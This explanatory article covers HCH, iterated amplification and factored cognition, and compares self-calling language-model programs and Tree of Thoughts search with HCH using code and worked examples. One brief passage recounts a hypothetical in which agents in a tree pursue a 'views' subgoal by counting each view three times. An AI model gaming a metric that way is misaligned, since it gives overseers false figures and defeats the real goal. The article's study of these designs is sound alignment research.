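# Language-model programs that call themselves, and how closely they approximate HCH

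## What are HCH and self-calling language-model programs?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary procedure for answering questions. A person gets a question and may ask copies of themselves further questions, and each copy may do the same with copies of its own. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want), published the idea in January 2016. He wanted an exact description of what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has. Nobody can run HCH, because it needs perfect copies of a human being and, in its pure form, infinitely many of them.

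Self-calling language-model programs have a structure similar to HCH's, but they can be run in practice. When the model receives a question, the program around it sends subquestions to fresh copies of the same model and uses their answers to produce a final answer. Researchers have written such programs since about 2021, often for practical reasons, such as handling a document too long to process at once or a coding job with too many parts. How closely such a program approximates HCH depends on HCH's precise definition.

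### Hugh and his machine

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, a repost of the 2016 text) defines HCH using a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had this machine. The definition is deliberately circular, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

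Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording, builds up the circular definition one level at a time, which is easier to follow. At level 0, Hugh has no machine and answers alone. At level 1, his machine imitates level-0 Hugh, so he can give parts of the question to copies who work alone. At level 2, his machine imitates level-1 Hugh, so the copies have helpers of their own. Suppose Hugh refuses to add more than two numbers himself. Alone, he can sum a list of two. At level 1, he can sum a list of four by asking for the total of each half and adding the replies. He can sum eight numbers at level 2 and 1,024 at level 9. HCH is the limit of this process. No finite level can sum every list, but for any particular list the answer stops changing after some level.

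Let F(M) be the answers Hugh gives when his machine is M. If M₀ is Hugh's unaided answers, then M₁ = F(M₀), M₂ = F(M₁), and so on. HCH is a fixed point of F, meaning a machine M that another round leaves unchanged, so that M = F(M).

Readers of the 2018 post asked how the recursion ever stops. Richard Kennaway asked why, if the real Hugh reacts to a question by consulting the machine, every copy below him would not do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no copy does any work. Other strategies avoid this. Hugh can answer what he can and split up the rest, he can send along a record of the questions higher up so that a copy notices when it is repeating them, and a copy can report back that it made no progress. Kennaway still suspected that this would only produce the answer Hugh would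 have reached by himself, faster. But for a question that would take Hugh a thousand years, that speed would be most of the benefit one could want.

The commenter cousin_it raised a harder objection, that an equation like M = F(M) may have many solutions, some of them strange. One example is a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever hears it into repeating it. If every copy gives that answer, then every Hugh hears it and gives it too, so the equation holds. Christiano agreed, replying that unless every chain of questions ends, even complete knowledge of Hugh does not single out one HCH. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method finding the right one on its own.

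The same ambiguity arises if Hugh answers some yes-or-no question by asking the machine that question and repeating its reply. A machine that replies "yes" is then consistent, and so is one that replies "no". Building up from level 0 settles the matter, since level-0 Hugh has no machine and has to give some answer, perhaps "I don't know", which all the later levels repeat. A method that only looks for a self-consistent machine has no such starting answer. The ambiguity goes away if each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, in some sense of "smaller" that doesn't let questions keep shrinking forever. The answers to the smallest questions then don't depend on the machine, the answers to the next smallest depend only on those, and so any two self-consistent machines must agree on every question. A program with a cap on the number of levels avoids this problem because it always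 stops, but the problem can return when someone trains a model on answers that copies of the same model helped to produce.

The definition also leaves out how long each Hugh may think. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, observed that HCH is a family of procedures, one for each choice of person and thinking time, and that the time Hugh's copies spend working must not count against his own. cousin_it asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, where each person has one day and can ask ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass one another references to stored material, and he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what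 the people in the tree would be doing all day, but nobody replied. The exchange illustrates the doubt about HCH, because much human understanding seems to need months of one person's thought, and it is unclear what many people working for one day each could do instead.

### Weak and strong HCH

The version described so far is weak HCH, in which Hugh asks a copy one question and gets one answer, and the copy then vanishes. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which Hugh can go back to a copy he has already consulted and continue the conversation, with the copy's earlier work still in place. Messages in strong HCH can also contain references to things too large to write out, such as a database, a book or another copy.

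Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a 900-page contract contradicts itself. In weak HCH, he has to paste the text into his subquestions or quote the clauses he guesses will matter. In strong HCH, he can send a reference to the contract, and the copy of him that receives it can open the pages it needs and pass references to single chapters to further copies. People use "HCH" for both versions, but Christiano has mostly meant the strong one since he introduced it.

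The gap between weak and strong HCH is large in theory. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replaces Hugh with a simple rule-follower who must finish each question in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the question's length. A weak HCH of such rule-followers can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. It does this by working backwards through a long computation. A copy that has to report the computer's state at step *i* asks other copies for the state at step *i* − 1 and for the nearby contents of the memory, applies one rule and answers. Writing down a step number as large as 2ⁿ takes only about *n* binary digits, so every question stays short even though the tree is enormous. Strong HCH can solve every problem in the larger class R, which holds every yes-or-no problem that some program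 can settle in finite time, because references let a copy handle numbers and intermediate results too long to write in a message. Both results assume that the tree can be any size and that every copy already has the right rules to follow, so they don't show whether an actual Hugh would think of those rules.

### Training a model towards HCH

Christiano's post also defines versions of HCH that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, which learns by trying to get a high score, max-HCHᴬ is the output that A produces when the score comes from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it, since each answer is an output of that algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the algorithm's full ability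 and that HCHᴾ probably could not.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a way to train such a system. A person, H, receives a question and asks the current model, X, a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next. H then writes a final answer, and X is trained to predict that answer directly from the original question. At first X's replies are noise, so X learns only the easy answers that H can give alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X's answers end up close to those that an exponentially large team of copies of H would give. The trained model answers directly, without going through the tree of subquestions, and may reach its answer in a way quite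 unlike how H split the question.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model was given a shuffling rule for up to 64 items and had to work out where an item lands after up to 63 applications of the rule. The question of where an item lands after 2*k* applications splits into two steps, finding where it lands after *k* applications and then where it lands after *k* more from there. The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H in all five tasks. The experiment is evidence that the training loop works when good splits are available, and Christiano and colleagues said it has no bearing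 on whether people can split up interesting real questions. Christiano and Amodei, writing about the method for OpenAI, called their exploration preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from people.

HCH and self-calling language-model programs both rely on an assumption about thinking called factored cognition. The research non-profit Ought, in *Factored Cognition*, describes this as dividing demanding reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and uses the word "recipe" for a program that specifies how to divide a task. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the strong form of the hypothesis as a hope that arbitrarily complex tasks break into simpler pieces, and those into simpler ones again, perhaps with an enormous slowdown. He also gave a limit, which is that nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower from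 the answers to simpler questions; somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns many such facts in training, but a tree of people who lack them and have no way to look them up cannot find them by dividing the question more finely.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To write a reply, software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

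A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the question, any accompanying documents and the reply so far. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step, in one continuous text, before it answers. Each step can draw on all the earlier ones that still fit in the window. Chain of thought is therefore the obvious alternative to splitting a question among copies of the model, each with its own window.

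Models get their abilities from training, which adjusts the network's numerical settings. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material chosen for some purpose. Imitation training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. Outcome training is reinforcement learning in which the score depends only on whether the final result succeeds, so the model can work differently from a person without lowering its score. This matters a lot when comparing a model with HCH, because Hugh's machine is by definition an imitation of Hugh.

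A REPL (read-eval-print loop) is an interactive programming session in which the computer runs each line of code as it is entered, shows the result, and keeps stored values for later lines. In some systems, a language model writes the code. A long document can then be stored in the session, and only the parts that the code prints take up room in the model's context window.

### A tree with thirteen nodes

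Christiano and colleagues illustrate splitting with a city that must choose between two designs for a public transit system. They begin with three subquestions, about usefulness, cost and risk. With small changes, and with a division of the risk question that they leave out, the example makes a regular tree:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers does each serve well or badly?
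    - How many people could each carry, and how many are likely to use it?
    - How fast and how reliable would each be?
  - Which costs less overall?
    - What would each cost to build?
    - What would each cost to maintain?
    - How much disruption and other non-financial harm would each cause?
  - What could go wrong with each?
    - What could delay construction?
    - What happens if far fewer people use it than planned?
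    - What happens if the city cuts the budget halfway through?

Each line is a node, meaning one run of a person or model on one question, with its own limited working space. The tree has one node at the top (the root), three in the middle and nine at the bottom, for a total of 13. Its recursion depth, the number of levels below the root, is 2. Adding another level, with three nodes under each bottom node, would bring the total to 40, and a tree of depth 10 built the same way would have 88,573 nodes.

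Each node sees little of what the others are doing. A bottom node sees only its own question. The one that estimates maintenance costs doesn't know that another is considering passenger numbers, and it may not have the two designs unless the node above copied them into the question or passed a reference. A middle node sees its question and three answers. The root sees the original question and the three answers from the middle nodes, but not the nine answers below them. If the node on cost leaves out that one estimate was a wild guess, the root cannot find this out, except in a strong version of HCH where it can go back and ask. The root also has to decide how to weigh a cheaper system against a faster one. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining the answers requires value judgements of this sort. Hugh makes them in HCH, while in a program they come from whatever the model absorbed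 in training.

Here is the same tree as a Python program. The function `model` sends text to a language model and returns the reply.

```python
def ask(question, depth):
    if depth == 0:
        return model("Answer this: " + question)
    parts = model("Write three subquestions, one per line: " + question)
    answers = []
    for part in parts.splitlines():
        answers.append(part + " " + ask(part, depth - 1))
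    notes = "\n".join(answers)
    return model("Answer this: " + question + "\nNotes:\n" + notes)
print(ask("Which of the two transit designs is better?", 2))
```

The recursion is in the seventh line, where `ask` runs `ask` again on a smaller question. Each of these runs is a self-call, a request to a fresh copy of the model that returns only an answer. The last line starts the root with a depth of 2, the three middle nodes run with a depth of 1, and at depth 0 the model has to answer directly. That makes thirteen runs of `ask` and twelve self-calls if the model writes three subquestions each time. A fourth line would add another branch to the tree. All the code around the model is the scaffold. The text a run can see is its active context, which is much smaller than the text stored across the whole tree.

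Even this ten-line program differs from Hugh in several ways. A counter decides when to stop splitting, whereas Hugh would use his judgement and answer an easy question immediately. The model must produce all three subquestions before it sees any reply, but the H of iterated amplification reads one answer before choosing the next question. The program also uses the model seventeen times for thirteen nodes, because each of the four upper nodes needs one use to split the question and another to combine the answers. Hugh would remember why he chose the three subquestions when combining their answers, but the model has no memory of this.

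The developer of this program decided in advance how it would split questions, so the model supplied only the wording. Ought later built a toolkit for writing programs of this kind. In recursive language models, a 2025 design by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, the model writes the code in a REPL, and that code also determines whether the question is split.

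## What must a program share with HCH to approximate it?

A program could approximate HCH by giving the answers HCH would give, or by working the way HCH works, with copies answering one another's questions. A pocket calculator adding 1,024 numbers gets the same total as Hugh's tree without using a tree. The ten-line transit program does use a tree, but it would recommend the wrong design if its model were poor enough.

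Christiano warned that HCHᴾ, his version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm P, is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. He expected HCHᴾ to predict worse but to be easier to build. One likely reason it would be easier to build is that P can learn from a real person using a real machine, whereas nobody has examples of HCH's answers.

Iterated amplification involves both senses of approximation, since the model is trained to match the tree's answers without keeping its structure. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu says the process most closely resembles HCH before the training step in each round, when copies of the current model divide up a task. A self-calling program is roughly this division of tasks without the training that follows.

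A program can have the same structure as HCH and still give different answers. Suppose each node has a 1% chance of departing from what Hugh would say, that these errors are independent, and that any one of them spoils the final answer. The tree with 13 nodes then matches Hugh's about 88% of the time, the one with 40 nodes about 67%, and the one with 88,573 nodes practically never. Real trees should do better, since a careful parent node will catch some mistakes. But Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also warns that more calls mean more chances for one to fail, and concludes that reliability has to grow along with capability. HCH has never been run, so nobody can measure how closely a program matches it on hard questions, though the program's structure can be inspected.

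### Three readings of HCH

What a program would have to achieve also depends on what HCH is for. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three interpretations of HCH.

HCH can be read as a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to define a person's "enlightened judgment". People test it against their intuitions, for example that such judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. HCH may fail some of these tests. Shimi borrows an argument that Joe Collman made about AI debate, which suggests that an altruistic Hugh might ignore the question and send back something more valuable to the world. That would be a strange result for a definition of good question-answering, and running a program cannot settle whether it is a fatal flaw. A program can approximate HCH in this sense only to the extent that its nodes judge as a thoughtful person would.

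HCH can also be read as what Shimi calls an intermediary alignment scheme, which is more concrete than a definition but less concrete than a design. He compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time and a good understanding of their own biases. HCH describes a mechanism as well as a target, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, so engineers can ask how closely they can approximate it and what that would require. This reading assumes that HCH is worth approximating, and it is the natural one for judging programs.

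Finally, HCH can be read as a model of computation, used to work out what a tree of question-answerers can compute. Hubinger's result about EXP uses this reading, with a simple rule-follower in Hugh's place. Shimi remarks that "Oracles Consulting OCO" would be a better name for this version, since it treats the human as a black box. Any question-answerer can serve as the black box, including a language model, so a self-calling program satisfies this reading up to its limits on time and storage.

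### What the definition requires

Most of what a program needs to approximate HCH follows from the equation M = F(M), where F(M) is what Hugh answers when he can consult M. In the list, a policy is a fixed rule for what to do in any situation, such as one model with one set of instructions.

1. Every node runs the same policy, because the same F applies at every level.
2. The policy stands in for a person's deliberation, because F describes Hugh.
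3. Each node can do only a bounded amount of work.
4. A node sees only its question and the answers it asked for, because nothing else passes between Hugh and the machine.
5. Every node can make self-calls, because every copy of Hugh has the machine.
6. The tree has no fixed cap on its depth, because a cap of *k* levels gives Mₖ, the *k*-th step of the build-up, and not M.
7. The node composes its own answer, because F(M) is whatever Hugh writes after hearing the replies.

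The equation leaves out only the bound on work. Ought supplies one in a thought experiment where you have 15 minutes for a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer seems immediate. Without such a limit, the root could do all the work itself and not use the copies. Ought also had a practical reason to keep each contribution small. Training a machine on human thinking requires recording that thinking as data, and the only concrete way Ought knew to do this was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

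Using the same policy everywhere matters because it lets people reason about an enormous tree by studying one node. If Hugh gives sensible answers whenever his helpers do, and he gives sensible answers alone, the whole tree should be sensible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because well-meaning agents can still go wrong together. In Zhu's example, a group of them is working to raise YouTube's revenue. Some propose the subgoal of increasing views, and others, who don't know what the views are for, pursue it by counting every view three times. If the nodes run different policies, people can't even start by studying one node, and each policy needs its own argument.

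The same program can answer every call, as HCH requires, even when the calls have different roles. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe a prover that writes proofs and a verifier that checks them, each able to call the other. They note that one program could play both parts if its input included a tag saying which part to play, which would make the role part of the question. Using a cheaper model at the lower nodes does depart from HCH, though perhaps only slightly if the two models behave alike.

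Without the requirement about deliberation, the other requirements would admit too many programs. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, splits a list in half, calls itself on each half and merges the results. It meets nearly all the other requirements but can't provide enlightened judgement.

### Why isolation matters

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested whether isolation is a handicap, as it would seem to be if a node that sees more can always ignore what it doesn't need. They trained models on the same worked solutions in two ways. Some models read the whole solution so far, as in chain of thought, while others read only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it.

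One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling gives 4, squaring gives 6 and adding 1 gives 7. A model with the full view has access to every earlier value at each step. If an inner value happens to equal the final answer throughout the training examples, the model can learn to copy that value instead of learning the rule. An isolated node can't learn to do this because it has no access to that value.

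The model with the full view needed more data to match the isolated model on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Its accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the isolated model remained accurate on much longer ones. The paper also proves that a model can be perfect on complete solutions and still fail when given one of the subproblems by itself. Both kinds of model learned from solutions that were already recursive, so the result is weaker evidence about an off-the-shelf model that a developer places in a tree.

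Ought gives a different reason for isolation, which is that it keeps each node's job clear. A worker can aim to return whatever is most helpful to the node that asked. If workers could also affect distant parts of the tree without going through that node, it would be less clear what they should try to do.

Strong HCH doesn't require complete isolation. In Zhu's description, copies can message one another directly and can read and write a shared memory. Ought's version is stricter and doesn't let anyone overwrite what another copy relies on. Practical systems also relax isolation. In the basic design of Yang, Srebro and Li, a parent gets back an answer but no longer sees the question it asked. For an experiment on logic puzzles, they let the parent keep the question and showed every node the original puzzle.

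### Self-calls, depth and who writes the answer

Yang, Srebro and Li distinguish two kinds of query in their formal account. A generator query sends text to a model, which returns text but cannot make further calls. A self-query starts a new run of the whole scaffold, which can issue its own queries. Only self-queries count towards their measure of recursion depth. A root that sends a thousand generator queries has a very wide tree that ends one level below the root.

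A cap on depth doesn't affect questions that Hugh could finish within it, but it does limit which questions the program can answer. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that, if each node's active context may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a recursive model with a constant depth cap is no more powerful than a single context that keeps summarising itself, whereas one with unlimited depth can solve every problem in EXP. Ought suggests a less restrictive way to keep the computation finite. Each node gets a budget of calls and chooses how to divide it among its subquestions, so the tree can go deep in one place and stay shallow in another.

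The last requirement is that the final answer reflect the judgement of whoever plays Hugh's role. Hugh can distrust a reply, ask again or overrule all his helpers. If a program generates several candidate answers and a separate scoring program picks one, the scoring program determines the final answer instead. Code that combines replies is a borderline case. Ought considered having each worker write a simple program, in advance, to combine the answers to their subquestions. The worker would still have chosen the method, but could not react to a surprising reply. Ought preferred to give the replies to a fresh worker, along with the previous worker's notes.

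### Four simple programs

Suppose the city puts its transit question to four programs, all built on the same model.

The first is a fixed chain of prompts. The developer's three prompts ask the model to list considerations, then estimate costs, then recommend a design, and each step reads the output of the one before. Ought calls a similar arrangement iteration and writes it as H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where each worker sees the question *x*, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. No worker in the chain can ask for help. But a chain of unlimited length that can use references to stored data can in principle carry out any computation, so it differs from HCH mostly in structure rather than in what it could compute.

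In the second program, the root call writes subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk, sends each to a plain model call, and uses the answers to write the recommendation. This corresponds to level 1 in the recursive definition of HCH, where Hugh has helpers but the helpers have none of their own. If the question about cost is too large for one call, that call still has to answer it without delegating any part.

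The third program lets every node do what the root does. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The same model runs at every node in a Python session, where it can launch a copy of itself on any subtask, wait for the result and use it in further code. The copies can launch their own copies, within explicit limits on depth and on the number of steps each may take. Training rewards success at tasks, so it doesn't require the model to work the way a person would.

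The fourth program puts several agents in one chat, where they read all of each other's messages until they settle on a design. An agent that would have estimated maintenance costs may instead agree with whichever agent posted first.

| Requirement | Fixed chain | Root with plain calls | Recursive self-caller | Shared chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | Same model, different prompts | Same model, but only the root can delegate | Yes | Yes, if instructions match |
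| Stands in for a person | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Bounded work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Per message, though the chat keeps growing |
| Isolation | Partial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-calls at every node | No | No | Yes | No |
| No fixed cap on depth | No | No, one level | Only if the developer sets none | No tree to cap |
| Node composes its answer | Each step writes its own text | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the chat ends |

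The program that calls itself recursively is closest to HCH in structure. The shared chat is harder to place, because strong HCH also allows direct messages and shared memory. But unlike an agent in the chat, a copy in strong HCH can still work on a narrow question while seeing little else.

Most of the requirements are matters of degree. Two models can be more or less alike, a node can receive a little more information than it requested, and a cap of 50 levels restricts a program much less than a cap of one. Resemblance to a person's deliberation also varies, but is much harder to measure than the others. Whether nodes below the root can make self-calls is nearly a yes-or-no matter, and so is who composes the answer, apart from borderline cases such as code that combines subanswers.

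### A language model is not Hugh

None of the four programs has a person in it, and this is a more serious difference from HCH than the table's second row suggests. Hugh is one person with one set of values and habits, whereas a language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people and is then reshaped by its developers with fine-tuning and often outcome training. The model may also answer very differently when the wording of a question changes, so a tree that runs one model throughout could be less uniform than it looks.

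A further objection is that even the first stage of training doesn't aim to produce something like a person. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay about models such as GPT-4, argues that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a human. A chemist who writes down a boiling point has read it off an instrument, but a model that predicts the next words has to know the number or work it out. The essay argues that it would be surprising if a model trained on such a different task came to think as people do. This argument is about what happens inside the network, so it doesn't settle how closely the model's written reasoning, which is what passes between nodes, resembles a person's.

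Zhu replies in the guide that people should stop picturing humans in the boxes. The base agent in Christiano's plan is a "corrigible" assistant, one that tries to help its operators and is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping. Zhu does not expect it to reason like its operator or reach the same conclusions, only to reason in ways the operator would approve of. HCH can be defined mathematically for such a model as well as for a human. If G(M) is the set of answers a given model produces when it can consult M, then a machine with M = G(M) is the HCH of that model.

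The reply works only if the base agent is capable enough. Zhu reports Christiano's view that chimpanzees could not reach arbitrarily complex ideas by reflecting for longer, but that most humans above some threshold of intelligence could. Zhu supports this by guessing that someone with an IQ of 180 might prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points might multiply the time by 100, so that someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. This assumes that extra time can always make up for less ability, which is the point in dispute. If a model is below the threshold, a larger tree won't get it past its limits.

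Replacing the human in HCH with the program's own model also gives up most of what made HCH interesting as an ideal. Every self-calling program approximates the HCH of its own model, even if that model is foolish or malicious, so knowing that it does is no reason to trust its answers. Christiano hoped that such systems would follow a person's enlightened judgement if the person were "suitably prudent and wise". When a model takes the person's place, someone has to establish that the model is prudent and wise by studying how it was trained and how it behaves.

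## Is tree search over lines of reasoning the same as splitting a question?

A program can arrange dozens of language-model calls in a tree without splitting the question. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts (Yao, Yu et al., 2023), a form of tree search in which the model proposes several possible next steps in its reasoning, a scorer rates them, and the program continues from the best ones. Only one branch has to succeed, because the branches are attempts at the same question, whereas decomposition produces different questions and the final answer depends on all of them.

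Tree of Thoughts and HCH both produce a tree of short model calls that each see only part of the whole, so it is easy to mistake Tree of Thoughts for something like HCH. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Yao and colleagues use "decomposing" a problem to mean cutting one line of reasoning into stages. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) describes the method as representing problems as "trees of subproblems", and IBM's online explainer *tree of thoughts* describes a central topic that leads to "branching subtopics". Both descriptions fit the transit tree better than they fit Tree of Thoughts.

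### AND/OR trees

Computer scientists represent both kinds of branching with an AND/OR tree, in which every node is a problem. To solve an OR node, you need to solve only one of its children, but to solve an AND node, you need to solve all of them. For example, a chess player looking for a forced win needs only one good move (OR), but it has to work against every possible reply (AND).

In these terms, a Tree of Thoughts has OR branches and the transit tree has AND branches. The AND label doesn't fit real questions exactly. The root of the transit tree could still recommend a design without the answer about risk, but the recommendation would ignore risk.

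### One puzzle by search

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13 (an example from Yao and colleagues), and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so three steps leave a single number. The player can choose from six pairs at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four operations available each time. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the figure that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives for four-number games.

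Tree of Thoughts doesn't try them all. The model proposes some first steps, and a second prompt asks the same model whether the numbers left over can still reach 24. It replies "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An ordinary program keeps the five best-rated lines and asks the model to continue each of them. Here is a small part of such a search, with what each node holds:

```
ROOT  sees: 4 9 10 13
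 |
 +-- OR  sees: 4 9 10 13; 13-9=4 (left 4 4 10)             keep
 |    |
 |    +-- OR  sees: 4 9 10 13; 13-9=4; 10-4=6 (left 4 6)   keep
 |    |    |
 |    |    +-- 4*6=24                                      solved
 |    |
 |    +-- OR  sees: 4 9 10 13; 13-9=4; 4+4=8 (left 8 10)   drop
 |
 +-- OR  sees: 4 9 10 13; 4+9=13 (left 10 13 13)           drop
```

The answer, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), uses nothing from the dropped branches. Each node contains the original puzzle and the history of its own line, much like an unfinished chain of thought, and has no access to the other lines. Nodes don't pass questions to each other either, since the search program decides which lines continue.

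### One question by decomposition

Suppose a school is taking 50 pupils and 5 teachers to a museum, and the pupils will share the whole cost equally. A coach seats 40 people and costs £350. Tickets are £8 for pupils and free for teachers, and lunch is £4 a head. How much does each pupil pay?

```
ROOT  sees: the question, then the answers below         -> £26.40
 |
 +-- AND  What do the coaches cost?
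 |        sees: 55 people, 40 seats a coach, £350 each   -> £700
 |
 +-- AND  What do the tickets cost?
 |        sees: 50 pupils at £8, 5 teachers free         -> £400
 |
 +-- AND  What do the lunches cost?
          sees: 55 people at £4                          -> £220
```

The root adds the answers to get £1,320 and divides by 50. If the lunch answer is missing, neither of the other answers can replace it, and the total is £220 short. A better scorer wouldn't help, because £700 for coaches and £400 for tickets are answers to different questions.

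Extra branches give a search more chances to succeed, unlike extra nodes in a decomposition, which add chances for error. If ten independent lines of search each have a 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time, but this helps only if the scorer can identify a successful line. The advantage of decomposition is that each node has a smaller job. A successful line of search has to solve the whole problem, while the node that works out the cost of lunch handles only that part.

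### How well does search work on the Game of 24?

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiment in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a list of 1,362 ordered from easy to hard. GPT-4 solved 4% of them when it wrote a single chain of thought. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 45% when the program kept one line of reasoning at each step and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the single chains had already gone wrong at the first step, and their fixed format didn't let the model go back.

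A single chain is a weak baseline because it uses far less compute than Tree of Thoughts. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4 wrote 100 chains for each puzzle and got credit if any of them was right, and it scored 49%. Tree of Thoughts cost about $0.74 a puzzle and the hundred chains about $0.47. Spending the same amount on chains would have bought about half as many again, which probably would not have closed the 25-point gap. The result is good evidence that search helped GPT-4. It also helped a later model, GPT-4o, which went from 9% with chain of thought to 88% with Tree of Thoughts in tests reported in *MDToC* (2025). These results are not evidence about factored cognition, because the program never divided a puzzle into parts whose answers it then had to combine.

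Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. Such a model can try a step, abandon it if it fails and try another, all in one context. Early ones were uneven at this. OpenAI's o1 solved 60 of 100 puzzles chosen because Tree of Thoughts had done poorly on them, according to *PEA* (2025), while a program that tried every expression solved all 100. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra gave models two lists of 25 puzzles and forbade them to use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%.

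*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each model up to 30 times on the 100 puzzles from the original experiment, with no search program. The best model averaged 95.9%, much better than the earlier results, but the worst scored zero. Many of the models were small versions such as GPT-5.4 mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably solve nearly all of these puzzles.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of search method. On the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, prompting and search strategies scored between 0.4% and 21.3%. A search can also propose the right step and still fail because the scorer discards it. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced the scorer with a perfect one, all three search methods they tested improved and gave more consistent results.

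The four-number game is a small puzzle, however. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites a bound on the number of possible states in the six-number version that is over 5,400 times larger than for four numbers, so success on the original game is weak evidence of how models would do on harder searches.

### Programs that do both

Many tasks need both kinds of branching. If the school could also go by train at £14 a head, the transport question would have two alternative answers, £700 by coach and £770 by train. Its node would keep the cheaper one and pass it up to be added to the cost of the tickets and lunches.

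The lists that Rahman and Mishra used have the same structure. The model has to solve all 25 puzzles (AND), but any valid expression solves a puzzle (OR). The models worked through each list in one conversation, and after wrongly declaring one puzzle impossible, they were more likely to say the same of later ones. A separate self-call for each puzzle would have prevented the first mistake from affecting the others, although Rahman and Mishra didn't try this.

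Tree of Thoughts uses some AND reasoning when it solves crosswords. The branches of the search are still alternative ways to fill the grid, but the scorer checks every remaining clue, and the program abandons a branch if any clue has become impossible to fill.

Tarau (2023), in *Full Automation of Goal-driven LLM Dialog Threads with And-Or Recursors*, built a system that alternates the two kinds of step. Given a short goal, it prompts the model for two or three alternatives (OR), then for three to five subgoals of each alternative (AND), and repeats this down to a set depth. It turns the results into Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "a if b and c", and a logic solver determines which goals follow from them. Another model call can act as an "oracle" that rejects irrelevant items. In a run on the causes of "Biased AI", the oracle accepted "Lack of diverse data" and rejected "Intellectual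 Property".

This is less like HCH than it looks. Each prompt includes the earlier goals on its path, so the nodes are less isolated than in weak HCH, and no node uses its children's answers to write its own. The subgoals in an AND branch can also be something other than tasks the goal requires. For the goal "Logic Programming", the model proposed three alternatives with five subgoals each, and the program assumed that all 15 subgoals were true. One was "Herbrand universe", which is a technical term from the field rather than a task. Tarau acknowledges that such items may be linked only by association, and warns that small changes in wording can drastically alter the result of a deep run. The paper has worked examples but no benchmark scores, so it shows that one program can alternate the two steps but gives little evidence that doing so improves the answers.

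*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang et al.) describes a prover and verifier that also form a mixed tree, because the prover needs to find only one proof that works, but the verifier has to accept every step of it.

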